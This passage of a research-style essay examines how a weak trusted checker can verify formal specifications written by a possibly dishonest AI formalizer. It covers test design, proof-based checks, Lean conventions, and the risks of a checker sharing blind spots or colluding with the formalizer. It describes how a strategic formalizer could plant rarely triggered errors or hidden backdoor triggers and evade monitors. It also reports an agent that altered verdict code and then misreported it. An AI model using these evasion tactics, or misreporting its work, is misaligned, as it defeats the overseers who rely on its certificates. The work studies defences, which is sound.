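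Using any two different languages isn't enough. When Dai and colleagues split the seeds at random and built one language from each half, the share of accepted specifications that were correct fell by 15% in relative terms, and by 34.5% when averaged task by task. The full method used about 1.4 times as many tokens as voting and 2.5 times as many as the round-trip check.

HumanEval/154 shows how much agreement can depend on the language. The task is to check whether one word contains another word or any of its rotations, but the description doesn't cover an empty second word. In ordinary logic, 13 of 22 valid samples required the answer True in that case, as the benchmark does, and two in a smaller class required False. In one artificial language, all ten samples required True, and in the other, eight of ten required False. A checker who saw only one of the two artificial languages would have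 found near-unanimous agreement and missed the ambiguity.

All of these studies measured unintentional errors. None included a formalizer that was trying to match a mistake the other models were likely to make. Using two languages offers no protection if the untrusted model writes in both, because it can express the same planted specification in each. A trusted model would have to write the comparison versions, and it should also supply the seeds, since their fragments become the vocabulary it has to work with.

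### When the trusted model can't do the task

Even an independent trusted formalizer is of limited use if it rarely produces a correct specification. Dai and colleagues report how often the model's initial samples contained at least one correct specification and how often each method accepted any specification.

| | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| A correct specification was among the samples | 39.17% | 12.97% |
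| The two-language method accepted something | 29.81% | 8.76% |
| The round-trip check accepted something | 64.60% | 52.00% |
| Plurality voting accepted something | 73.27% | 48.77% |

Voting can't select a correct specification when none of the candidates is correct, so it accepted only wrong ones for at least 34% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 36% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. The two-language method accepted a specification for far fewer tasks. Its other failures were mostly refusals, many of which occurred because no two specifications matched across the languages or because Z3 couldn't determine whether they did.

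A refusal is safer than a wrong certificate, but it gives little information about an untrusted submission. If a trusted sample is correct with probability c, it fails to match a correct submission with probability 1 − c. It fails to match a wrong submission with probability 1 − s, where s is the probability that the trusted model makes the same error. If that error is rare, 1 − s is almost 1. If c is 80%, a mismatch is then up to five times as likely for a wrong submission as for a correct one, which is good reason to suspect the submission.

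Only about 8.6% of GPT-5.4 mini's direct attempts on LiveCodeBench were correct. At that rate, a single sample would fail to match a correct submission 91.4% of the time. Even if it never matched a wrong submission, a mismatch would be almost no evidence that the submission is wrong. Mismatches are least informative on tasks that the trusted model can't do, which are the tasks where people most need a stronger formalizer.

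A mismatch can still be useful if the solver returns an example on which the two specifications differ. For HumanEval/135, it could return the list [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] with the output −1, which one specification accepts and the other rejects. Anyone who understands the task can see that the right answer is 1, and can therefore tell which specification is wrong on this example without reading either.

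## Can test cases and edge cases find an error that was placed to avoid them?

A checker can come up with examples like the list [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] without a second formalization. It chooses an input and an output, decides from the English whether the specification should accept the pair, and runs software to see whether it does. Nobody has to read the formal text or a description of it, so misleading names and vague words don't affect the result. But a formalizer that can predict which examples the checker will choose can plant an error that none of them reveals.

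### Four kinds of test

A program's specification usually has a precondition, which defines the inputs the program has to handle, and a postcondition, which defines the correct outputs for each of those inputs. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests specifications with valid inputs, invalid inputs, correct outputs and wrong outputs. Its example is a program that searches a sorted list for a number and returns the number's first position, counting from 0, or −1 if the number isn't in the list.

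| Test | Example | Right verdict | Faulty specification that the example exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid input | The list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] | Accept | Requires each number to be larger than the one before |
| Invalid input | The unsorted list [3, 2, 3] | Reject | Checks only the length of the list |
| Correct output | −1 when searching the first list for 24 | Accept | Has no case for a missing number |
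| Wrong output | 3 when searching the first list for 20 | Reject | Allows any position where the number occurs |

A specification that is too weak accepts something it should reject, so only tests with invalid inputs or wrong outputs can reveal the weakness. The planted sorting specification, which compares sets instead of counting repetitions, would pass every test with a correct output.

The software project *FormalizeWithTest* relies on tests of this kind. It inserts known input–output pairs into a Lean specification and tries to prove or disprove that the specification accepts them. In a trial on 17 specifications, ten passed, one was provably wrong and six remained undecided. According to the project's description, passing every test gives high confidence that the specification is faithful, but even a specification that accepts every output would pass.

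Valid inputs are still useful for testing a dishonest formalizer's work, because a proof covers only the inputs that the precondition admits. Suppose the formalizer writes a faithful postcondition for sorting but adds the precondition that the list contains no repeated values. A program that sorts payments but drops duplicates then gets a valid certificate, because it correctly sorts every list without repeated values. Testing whether the precondition admits [2, 2, 1] would expose the error.

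### What the contestants' tests caught

Agarwal and colleagues took their 581 tasks from Codeforces, a programming contest website. After a contestant's program passes the official tests, other contestants can try to break it with their own input, called a *hack*. An input that the site rejects becomes an invalid-input test. If the site accepts the input and the program answers wrongly, the input and the answer become a wrong-output test. The average task has 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid inputs, 78 correct outputs and 55 wrong outputs.

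The specifications are for Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. They are logical conditions that a computer can't normally run, so the researchers extended a Verus feature that converts them into Rust code. For each test, their system first tries to determine by proof whether the example satisfies the specification, and runs the converted code if that fails. There is no proof that the converted code matches the specification. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but a dishonest formalizer might look for places where the two differ.

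The models could try their drafts on three sample tests, all with valid inputs or correct outputs. A specification counted as correct only if it also gave the right verdict on every hidden test.

| Model | Gave the right verdict on all valid inputs and correct outputs | Gave the right verdict on all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

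Three open-weight models scored between 21.5% and 25.5% on all tests. The study dates from May 2026, so newer models would probably do better. Of the GPT-5.3-Codex specifications that accepted everything they should, about a quarter also accepted something they shouldn't.

One task asks for pairs of numbers that have no common factor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex's specification only checked that the numbers in a pair weren't both even, and two hacks exposed this with the pair (3, 6). Another task asks for four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible value of P²/S, where P is the perimeter and S the area. The model wrote a function to compare rectangles by this value but never used it, so the specification accepted any rectangle the sticks could form. Someone skimming the code could easily see the function and assume the specification required the best rectangle.

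Agarwal and colleagues say that the hacks exposed failures that the official tests missed entirely. But the drop between the two columns comes from adding all the tests with invalid inputs or wrong outputs, most but not all of which were hacks. The drop therefore shows that such tests are necessary, but not how much better hacks are than wrong outputs made more simply, such as by changing one number in a correct answer. Hacks also supplied some of the valid inputs and correct outputs, so the first column already includes part of their effect.

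The researchers also estimated that, for specifications that failed the full set of tests, a few dozen tests of each kind would usually have been enough to find a failure. Honest errors therefore seem to show up on many tests. But the estimate leaves out specifications whose errors none of the tests reveal, and a strategic formalizer would try to write one of those.

The tests caught errors that an AI judge missed. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications, it accepted 49 of the 191 that compiled but failed a test (25.7%). It also rejected 26 of the 336 that passed every test. Those rejections may be false alarms, but some of the 26 specifications could contain real errors that the tests missed.

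### The chance that a random test reveals the error

Suppose an error is visible on a share p of all possible test cases, and the checker draws n cases at random. The chance that at least one of them reveals the error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each independent test case has probability p of exposing the error, 1,000 cases have a 63% chance of exposing it when p is 0.001, but only a 0.1% chance when p is 0.000001. A 95% chance requires about 3/p cases, which is 3,000 for the first value of p and three million for the second.

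Random tests can have a high chance of exposing an honest error. Among large random numbers, about 14% of pairs have a common factor without both being even, so 20 random pairs would expose GPT-5.3-Codex's mistake about 95% of the time. A formalizer could hide a similar weakness by testing for every common prime factor below 1,000 and ignoring the larger ones. Only about one random pair in 13,000 would then reveal the error, so 1,000 pairs would find it about 7% of the time.

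The value of p also depends on how the checker draws the cases. Suppose the formalizer adds to the planted sorting specification that the output must be no longer than the input. The specification then rejects outputs with extra repetitions, such as [1, 1, 2, 3] for [3, 1, 2], so the error is visible only when the input itself contains a repeated value. If the checker draws five numbers from 1 to 10, the list contains a repeat with probability

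1 − (10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6)/10⁵ ≈ 70%.

If the checker draws the numbers in each list from all 32-bit integers, a common range for whole numbers in software, about two lists in a billion contain a repeat. Even a million such lists have only about a 0.2% chance of including one with a repeat.

The test must also include a wrong output that the specification accepts. For the input [2, 2, 1], the planted specification wrongly accepts [1, 2] but rejects [2, 1], which is unsorted, and [1, 3], which contains a new value. A checker who tries only the last two wrong outputs will see both correctly rejected and miss the error.

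Drawing the numbers in some test lists from a small range would reliably produce repeats. A formalizer can make the error rarer to avoid detection, for example by letting the program drop duplicates only when the list contains one particular 32-bit number. But the program must then sort every other list correctly to get its certificate. The rarer error would not help certify a program that always drops duplicates, but it could be enough to certify one with a hidden trigger, like the backdoors described in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*.

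### Why tests lose value once the formalizer knows them

The formula assumes that the formalizer chose its error without knowing which cases the checker would draw. If the formalizer knows all 1,000 cases, it can choose an error that none of them reveals, and the chance of detection is zero. Publishing more tests restricts the formalizer somewhat, but it can keep looking for an error that passes them all.

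Tests work better when the checker draws them after the formalizer has submitted a final specification. The formalizer may still know how the checker draws tests and choose an error that each test is unlikely to reveal, but it can't rule out detection unless the checker's method never produces a case that reveals the error. The checker can improve the odds by mixing several methods, such as drawing values from both small and large ranges and building lists that contain repeats.

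Keeping a fixed set of tests secret also works, but the tests become less secret with use. If a system returns the failing example so that the formalizer can revise its specification, the formalizer learns one of the tests and can write a special case for it. Even a rejection without the example gives the formalizer some information. The tests in Agarwal and colleagues' benchmark were hidden from the models during the task, but they came from a public website, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

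### Who knows the right answers?

A fresh test is useful only if the checker has the right verdict for it. Programmers call the source of that verdict an *oracle*. Codeforces has software that recognizes valid inputs and correct outputs for its own problems, but most requirements have no such software.

If a working program already exists, running it is an easy substitute. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this to train models that write specifications for existing Dafny programs. In one example, a program returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. For [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] it returns 5, and an AI model generates plausible wrong answers such as 14 (the sum), 100 and 3. For the empty list, the model generates 99. One weak specification requires a nonempty list and an output at least as large as every element. It rejects only the 3, one of the four wrong answers,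 so it scores 25%. The 99 counts as not rejected because a specification that excludes an input places no limit on the output for that input.

The training reward increases with the share of wrong answers that a specification rejects. But these answers count as wrong only because the program doesn't return them. If an untrusted model wrote a sorting program that drops duplicates, the oracle would treat [1, 2] as the correct output for [2, 2, 1] and might use [1, 2, 2] as a wrong answer. The faithful specification would then lose points for accepting [1, 2, 2].

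The checker could write a separate program instead. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 tasks where GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification and each input had a single correct output. The model wrote a correct Python program for 153 of them (81.8%). A trusted model may therefore be able to supply correct outputs even when it can't write a reliable specification.

However, an oracle that is sometimes wrong produces false alarms. If it errs independently on 1% of cases, a faithful specification will fail at least one of 100 tests about 63% of the time, and someone has to settle each disagreement. When a task is too hard for the checker in general, brute force may still give right answers on small cases. For the rectangle task, a simple program can try every choice of four sticks from a short list. But the formalizer can plant an error that appears only on long lists.

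In research mathematics, finding a case that exposes an error may take an expert. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes a Lean library for statistical learning theory in which three false statements passed several rounds of AI review. The AI agent couldn't prove them and kept proposing larger changes to the proofs. A person discovered that the statements were false by constructing explicit counterexamples. One of the statements failed only for certain parameter values.

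### Using proofs instead of samples

A proof can cover every input, so it works however rare the inputs that reveal the error are. For the planted sorting specification, the checker could use a trusted prover to try to show that every accepted output has the same length as the input. This follows from the faithful specification but not from the planted one, which accepts [1, 2] for [2, 2, 1]. If the prover finds no proof, it may be too weak, but if it finds that counterexample, the specification is wrong.

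The checker still has to think of the right consequence to test. A formalizer that expects a test on length could require the same set of values and the same length, which still allows the output [1, 1, 2] for the input [2, 2, 1]. If it also expects a test on the total, it could add a requirement that the sums be equal, and the specification would still accept [1, 1, 2, 3, 3] for [1, 2, 2, 2, 3].

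Theorems need an additional precaution. Suppose the checker asks a prover to derive a consequence of the extreme value theorem from the version with swapped quantifiers. The prover could ignore that version and use the real theorem from Mathlib, so the checker has to make the real theorem unavailable.

Uniqueness is a particularly useful consequence to test, and 489 of the 581 Codeforces tasks have only one correct output for each input. If a specification for such a task accepts the correct output for every input, and a prover shows that it never accepts two outputs for the same input, then it accepts only correct outputs and is sound. The checker doesn't need to know the correct outputs or guess a tempting wrong one. All the planted sorting specifications above would fail this test, even if very few inputs reveal their errors.

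The argument assumes that the specification accepts the correct output, but the formalizer could write one that doesn't. For example, a specification for sorting that accepts only the sorted list with duplicates removed still has a unique output for every input. The checker can catch this error only by testing the correct output for a list with a repeated value. It again depends on choosing an input that reveals the error, but it no longer has to invent wrong outputs.

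Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, use the uniqueness of answers to find unfaithful formalizations of mathematics problems. They leave a blank for the answer in the formal statement and have a prover try several candidates. If a problem has only one answer but Lean accepts proofs for two, the statement must be unfaithful. In their example, children share 12 candies and each gets four, so there are three children. The formalizer left out the condition that each child gets four, so the statement required only a number that divides 12. A prover could then prove it with 3 or with 6.

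Lin and colleagues trained two small provers, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, to look for formal statements that can be proved with more than one answer. The provers' reward doubled when one proof worked for two or more answers. On 626 problems formalized by GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, the two provers flagged 1.8%. Across all runs on three open-weight formalizers, Lin and colleagues flagged 225 statements, or 6.1%. In a comparison on those formalizers' statements, the smaller prover flagged 2.7% and a 119-billion-parameter prover without this training flagged 1.9%, so training a model to look for double answers can matter more than its size.

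Two AI judges, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, agreed that 187 of the 225 flagged statements were unfaithful and that 17 were faithful. After the researchers told them that two answers had passed and asked why, both judges changed their verdicts on all 17. Such a leading question could persuade a judge of something false, but here the two proofs already showed that each statement was unfaithful, provided the problem had only one answer.

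The method misses many errors. In the main test on the open-weight formalizers, the two provers proved at least one answer for only 46% of the statements. A strategic formalizer could also write a wrong statement that only one answer satisfies. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some unfaithful statements have this property and that a clean result doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

Some other proof-based tests are mostly useful for honest errors. Trying to prove the negation of a statement can reveal that it claims too much, as with the extreme value theorem on an empty set. But once the formalizer has supplied a valid proof of a statement, this test can't catch a planted error, because the negation can't be proved unless Lean is inconsistent.

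Automatic searches for counterexamples have the same limitation. *FVSpec* (2026) describes a system that turns tests of Python code into Lean theorems. When its AI agent couldn't work out a function's return type, it used a type with only one possible value. The resulting theorem was that the function returns that value, which is true of any function with that return type, so the search found no counterexample even though the theorem was useless.

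Contradictory hypotheses, like those in the earlier olympiad inequality, need a separate test. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* gives another example, about an infinite repeating word whose shortest period is N. The Lean version required that no number smaller than N be a period. But in Lean, 0 counts as a period of every word, because shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged. No word could therefore satisfy the hypotheses.

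A prover may miss a contradiction, so the checker can instead require the formalizer to supply an example and prove that it satisfies all the hypotheses. Lean can check the proof, and no such example exists for the faulty statement about periods. The formalizer could still add a hypothesis that only trivial cases satisfy, so the checker should ask for examples from the cases that matter.

An unexpectedly easy proof can also be a sign that the formal statement is wrong. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* describes a formal version of Erdős Problem 124 that was weaker than the problem Erdős intended. Nobody noticed until Aristotle, an AI system made by Harmonic, found a trivial proof. A strategic formalizer could make its own proof look long and difficult, so the checker should have a trusted prover look for a short one.

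### Errors that depend on Lean's conventions

Lean gives a value to some expressions that mathematicians leave undefined or would calculate differently. For natural numbers (0, 1, 2, and so on), 2 − 3 is 0. Dividing by zero or taking the square root of a negative real number gives 0. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* also warns that Lean's integral of a function that isn't integrable is 0. It advises translators to substitute special values and compare the result with the original problem.

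These conventions often cause honest errors. One benchmark problem uses the expression b² − 4b + 5, where b is a positive whole number. For b = 1 the value should be 2. The Lean version used natural numbers, so 1 − 4 became 0 and the result was 5, which made the formal statement false.

A formalizer could also use the conventions to make a requirement trivial. Suppose the English requirement is that a withdrawal must never take an account below zero, and the formalizer writes it as balance − withdrawal ≥ 0. If both amounts are natural numbers, this is true for every withdrawal, including one of 3 from a balance of 2, so a program that ignores the balance would get a valid certificate.

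Static checkers look for such expressions without running anything. When the ones built for *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* find a subtraction, for example, they try to prove from the hypotheses that the second number is no larger than the first, and issue a warning if they can't. The researchers ran their checkers on 13 versions of five benchmarks, with about 10,000 problems in total, and got 4,833 warnings. Only 398 came with a proof that something was wrong, and half of those were extra axioms in a single benchmark. The totals count some problems more than once because several versions overlap.

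Many of the other warnings are false alarms, because the necessary condition may be in a definition that the checker doesn't examine. On one benchmark, filtering the warnings with an AI model reduced them from 427 to 277 and kept all the known real problems. A person can manage to review that many, and a weak checker can run the software without understanding the mathematics.

But the checkers find only the patterns on their list, and the planted sorting specification contains no subtraction or division. A formalizer can also silence a warning by assuming the condition that the software tries to prove. If it assumes that the withdrawal is no larger than the balance, the warning about balance − withdrawal disappears, but the theorem no longer covers the withdrawals that could cause a problem. The checker could expose this with one valid-input test, a request to withdraw 3 from a balance of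 2.

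## What if the checker shares the generator's blind spots or cooperates with it?

Solvers and static checkers apply the same rules whoever wrote the specification. But when a model judges whether a specification matches the English, its verdict may depend on its relationship to the formalizer. Suppose an AI checker accepts the planted sorting specification, which requires only the same *set* of elements. The checker may share the formalizer's mistaken belief that repetitions don't matter. It may understand the requirement but be too lenient because the specification resembles something it would have written. Or it may engage in *collusion*, deliberately accepting a fault it sees because the two models share an aim.

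A formalizer that plants errors benefits from being similar to the checker, even if the checker is honest. If the two models tend to overlook the same errors, the formalizer can roughly predict the checker's verdict by judging its own drafts.

### What each would look like in data

Suppose a checker accepts 20 of 100 unfaithful statements from one formalizer but only 10 of 100 from other models. The difference could come from a shared mistake, favouritism, collusion, or the formalizer's errors being harder to see, and the acceptance rates alone don't show which.

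Changing one thing at a time is more informative. The table gives the results we would expect if only one of the three explanations were true.

| Test | Shared mistake | Favouring similar output | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checker formalizes the same English itself | It usually makes the same mistake | It usually gets it right | It may get it right |
| The checker judges a faithful version | It tends to reject it | It accepts it | It accepts it |
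| A third model rewords the unfaithful version without changing its meaning | The checker still accepts it | The checker accepts it less often | Hard to predict |
| Which errors pass | Those that both models make | Those from similar models, useful or not | Those that serve the common aim |

The last column is the least reliable because a colluding checker that recognizes a test could give the same answers as an honest checker with a blind spot. These tests can therefore expose collusion but can't rule it out.

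*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested whether models accept their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, and controlled for some simpler explanations. Six models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged wrong answers from all six in a fresh session, without being told who had written them. The statistical analysis accounted for some judges being more lenient overall and for some models' errors being easier to accept. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were still consistently higher when the judge had produced it. This could be favouritism, but a model that misread an image the first time may misread it again.

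When a comparison includes right answers, a judge may rate its own family's output highly because the output is better rather than because of bias, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes from earlier work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) deals with this by comparing a judge's ranking of its own medical answer with outside judges' rankings of the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outsiders did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges favoured their own work even without a label.

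*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), by contrast, found no favouritism. It compared AI and human scores for answers from three models, then subtracted any effect that judges from other families also showed. The remaining preference for a judge's own family was within 0.04 standard deviations of zero in all three cases, no more than chance would produce. Favouritism therefore seems to depend on the models and the task, and nobody appears to have measured it for formal specifications.

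### How similar are the models?

Shared mistakes are better documented. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered wrongly. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

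One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement that the two models were related. So if two models are released under different developers' names, that is weak evidence that they will make different mistakes.

The same work includes a simple simulation of an AI judge, in which an answer counts as correct if it matches the judge's own. This rule leaves no room for favouritism, yet the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same developer. Shared mistakes alone can therefore produce what looks like favouritism. The judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked right answers as wrong on questions they had got wrong. Similarly, a weak checker reviewing a strong formalizer will reject faithful statements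 that it misunderstands and accept errors that it shares.

Accurate models agree often just because they are usually right, so a measure of similarity has to allow for that. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of questions. If their errors were independent, they would be both right or both wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. Researchers can compare the observed rate, c_obs, with this expected rate, c_exp:

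κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

If the two models were both right or both wrong on 91% of the questions, κ would be 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. Independent errors give 0, and a perfect match gives 1. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes into account the models' confidence in each option.

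Nine AI judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, with no answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model did better, getting 51% right against 41% for Qwen2.5-7B. Across the models, judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this is legitimate, since better models deserve better marks and also resemble good judges more. After allowing for the models' accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

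Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Mistakes were more similar among the more accurate models. They note that these are correlations, and all their similarity scores come from multiple-choice questions. Because they define similarity by shared mistakes, the result doesn't show whether a judge repeats a model's errors or favors its style.

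In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied when checkers accept wrong answers, using 37 open models and nine sets of tasks. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the solver's in wording and content, the more wrong answers it accepted. Models that were better at solving the tasks accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Among these models, which had at most 72 billion parameters, a stronger checker is therefore most useful if it comes from a different family.

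The evidence on newer models is less worrying. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared the errors that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made when checking other models' work against written criteria. The overlap between their errors averaged 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. But some overlap arises by chance, and the amount depends on how often the judges are wrong. If two judges err independently on 10% of items each, both are wrong on about 5% of the items that at least one gets wrong. If they each err on 30%, that overlap rises to about 18%. The low figures suggest that these judges aren't interchangeable, but they don't show that the errors are independent.

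In practice, a second model often helps, though it is hard to say why. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model from another developer, did no better than Opus. Song's records for the same-model reviews also lack the raw output, so those results are less reliable.

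### What collusion needs

People who use trusted monitoring assume that the checker is safe and therefore won't collude. Collusion is a risk if that assumption is wrong, or if they use a second strong model as the checker because no trusted one can follow the work. None of the studies described so far observed a formalizer and a checker colluding, so what follows is reasoning about incentives.

The generator and checker can collude only if getting the unfaithful statement past the check is a goal for both, or leads to something that is. They also need a way to coordinate so that the checker can identify which faults to overlook, and the checker must have no stronger incentive to report them.

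That last condition can be written as a comparison. Suppose the checker gains g if the statement passes and r if it reports a real error. If it passes an error, people discover this later with probability q, and the checker then loses l. Reporting is the better choice for the checker when

r + ql > g.

With g = 10 and l = 20, the reward for reporting must exceed 9 if the chance of discovery is 5%, but only 2 if the chance is 40%. So later audits and rewards for finding errors can partly substitute for each other.

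Rewards have to depend on confirmed errors, or the checker will benefit from raising false alarms. An error such as the output [1,2] for the input [2,2,1] is easy to confirm, but a dispute over what the English means may not be easy to settle. The comparison also assumes that the checker cares about the rewards people offer. If it has other aims, r may matter little to it.

Choosing a checker from a different family makes a shared aim less likely, because another developer will have used different training data and rewards. It should also reduce shared mistakes and favouritism, although the Google and Writer models show that models labelled as different families can still have these problems. If the two models do share an aim, choosing different families doesn't prevent them from coordinating.

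Training the checker separately matters most when the alternative is to train it together with the formalizer. A joint training run that rewards both models whenever a statement passes gives them a shared incentive to get statements passed, faithful or not. A checker trained separately, and rewarded for correct verdicts on statements already known to be faithful or unfaithful, doesn't get that incentive from its training.

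The people running the check can make coordination harder by keeping the two models from sharing a conversation, memory or files. But the checker still has to read the formal statement, which the formalizer wrote. Removing comments and replacing names makes it harder to pass messages through that text. Isolation is also weaker between two copies of one model, which may reach the same decision from the same situation without communicating. It has no effect on mistakes that both models learned in training.

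### Two provers who cannot talk to each other

Computer science has a precise version of this problem, in which separating two untrusted parties gives a weak checker a guarantee. Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson introduced *multi-prover interactive proofs* in 1988. A verifier with little computing power questions two provers with unlimited computing power, who may lie. The provers can agree on a plan beforehand but can't communicate once the questions begin.

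Suppose two provers, A and B, claim that a map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. The verifier picks a border at random and asks A for the colours of the regions on both sides. It asks B for the colour of one of those regions, picked at random. It accepts if A's two colours differ and B's answer matches A's colour for that region.

If the claim is true, the provers can agree on a valid colouring and always pass. If it is false, at least one border must have the same colour on both sides in B's answers, because B sees only the name of one region and so B's plan amounts to a fixed colouring of the map. If the verifier picks that border, A has to name two different colours, and at least one of them disagrees with B's. The verifier asks B about that region half the time. On a map with 100 borders, the verifier therefore catches the provers with probability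 at least 1/200 in each round, and above 99% over 1,000 rounds.

The argument fails if the provers can talk to each other. B would learn which border A was asked about, and they could invent different colours for the regions on either side every time. One prover answering both questions could do the same.

The verifier could read the whole colouring of a small map, but cross-examination becomes useful when the full evidence is too long to read. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that two isolated provers can convince a verifier of claims whose written evidence would be exponentially longer than the claim. With one prover, or two who communicate, the verifier can check only problems that a computer could solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory, which most researchers believe is a smaller class of problems.

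The two-prover guarantee does not apply when the provers are a formalizer and a checker and the verifier is a person, because it depends on a formal definition of a valid colouring. Under that definition, a false claim must lead to a contradiction somewhere, whatever the provers planned. Faithfulness to English has no such definition. If two models both interpret sorting as preserving only the set of elements, both will answer that [1,2] is a correct output for [2,2,1]. They can answer every further question consistently without breaking any formal rule, so only someone who understands the requirement can see that they are wrong.

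So the models can defeat cross-examination about meaning by planning in advance, although planning doesn't help the provers in the colouring game. The models don't even need a plan if their training has already given them the same misreading. Cross-examination can still work for parts of the requirement that the verifier can state formally, such as the length of the output, but a proof could often settle those parts directly.

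Ordinary review also breaks the rule against communication, because the checker reads what the formalizer wrote. An independent second formalization is closer to what the theory assumes, but the two models could still make the same error.

### When one model writes and reviews

The system in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* separates its AI agents, but they all come from one model family, and almost all were Claude Opus 5.5. The agents wrote all the code, definitions and proofs. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but nobody read the rest.

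Most kinds of solver certificate in this system have two checkers, one from the proof assistant Isabelle and a faster one written in Rust. Separate agents wrote them, and different software verified them. But the agents working in Rust read the Isabelle definitions to copy their meaning line by line, so a mistake in a definition could end up in both checkers.

The paper acknowledges that using separate sessions doesn't make errors independent, and cites Knight and Leveson's experiment. The danger of shared errors is limited for proofs, because different kernels and solvers check the two programs. Specifications, reviews and the code that reads input files have no comparable safeguard. The paper suggests using a model from a second family for one member of each pair.

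Reviews in separate sessions were still useful. A specification of a language that the verifier Verus uses between a program and its solver queries failed four of six reviews, while an automatic validator reported full success every time. In one round, the reviewer built an example in which the system certified a false result. Reviewers from the same family can evidently find serious errors, but the count leaves out any fault that all six reviews missed, and a shared blind spot would cause them to miss the same faults.

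The study didn't settle whether agents would cheat or collude, and the paper acknowledges that its data can't distinguish honest errors from gaming. Most agents instructed to deceive the system's checks refused or stopped. One of these had already altered the code that prints the verdict, but reported that it had created nothing. Because that agent had been told to deceive, the episode shows little about what agents would do unprompted. It does show why a reviewer should inspect the files and not rely on an agent's account of them.

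### An invalid proof that passed two checkers

Proof checkers have no aims and can't collude, but a proof can still exploit weaknesses in two of them at once. Lean's kernel has several alternatives, written separately so that people can run a proof through more than one. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual reason, that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

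On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

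In a postmortem quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in the kernel and one in nanoda. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a short example on July 28, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug about a week earlier.

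Neither program had the other's bug, as the usual argument for separate checkers predicts, but that argument doesn't cover a proof built to exploit a different bug in each. An accidental error would be very unlikely to trigger both bugs. Someone constructing a proof to do so needs only one combination that works, much as a strategic formalizer needs only one misstatement that passes.

A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because the relevant part of its code is a port of the kernel's. Someone who knew only that all three programs accepted the disproof couldn't have told this copied bug from the unrelated one.

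It isn't known whether the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule it out. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that both bugs surfaced around the same time because models had become strong enough to find them.

De Moura concludes that a separate kernel is still worthwhile, since the invalid proof needed two distinct bugs, but people must keep both programs up to date. Lean's release notes (2026) give the same advice to anyone who must handle malicious proofs. The notes for a later release describe further kernel bugs, some of which could affect even the recommended way of checking proofs unless people also ran an external checker such as nanoda.

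In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released about 17 million lines of Lean as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude's help. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, the organizations behind Lean and Mathlib ran the code through separate proof checkers before expressing confidence in it. They also checked that the theorem in the code was the Riemann hypothesis, which proof checkers cannot do.

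## Which arrangements leave a weak checker less to catch?

For the Riemann hypothesis, someone had to compare the theorem in 17 million lines of Lean with the conjecture mathematicians had in mind. This comparison is easier if a trusted person settles the formal statement before the AI starts the proof. A program can then confirm that the AI proved that exact statement, without interpreting any English.

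### Settling the statement first

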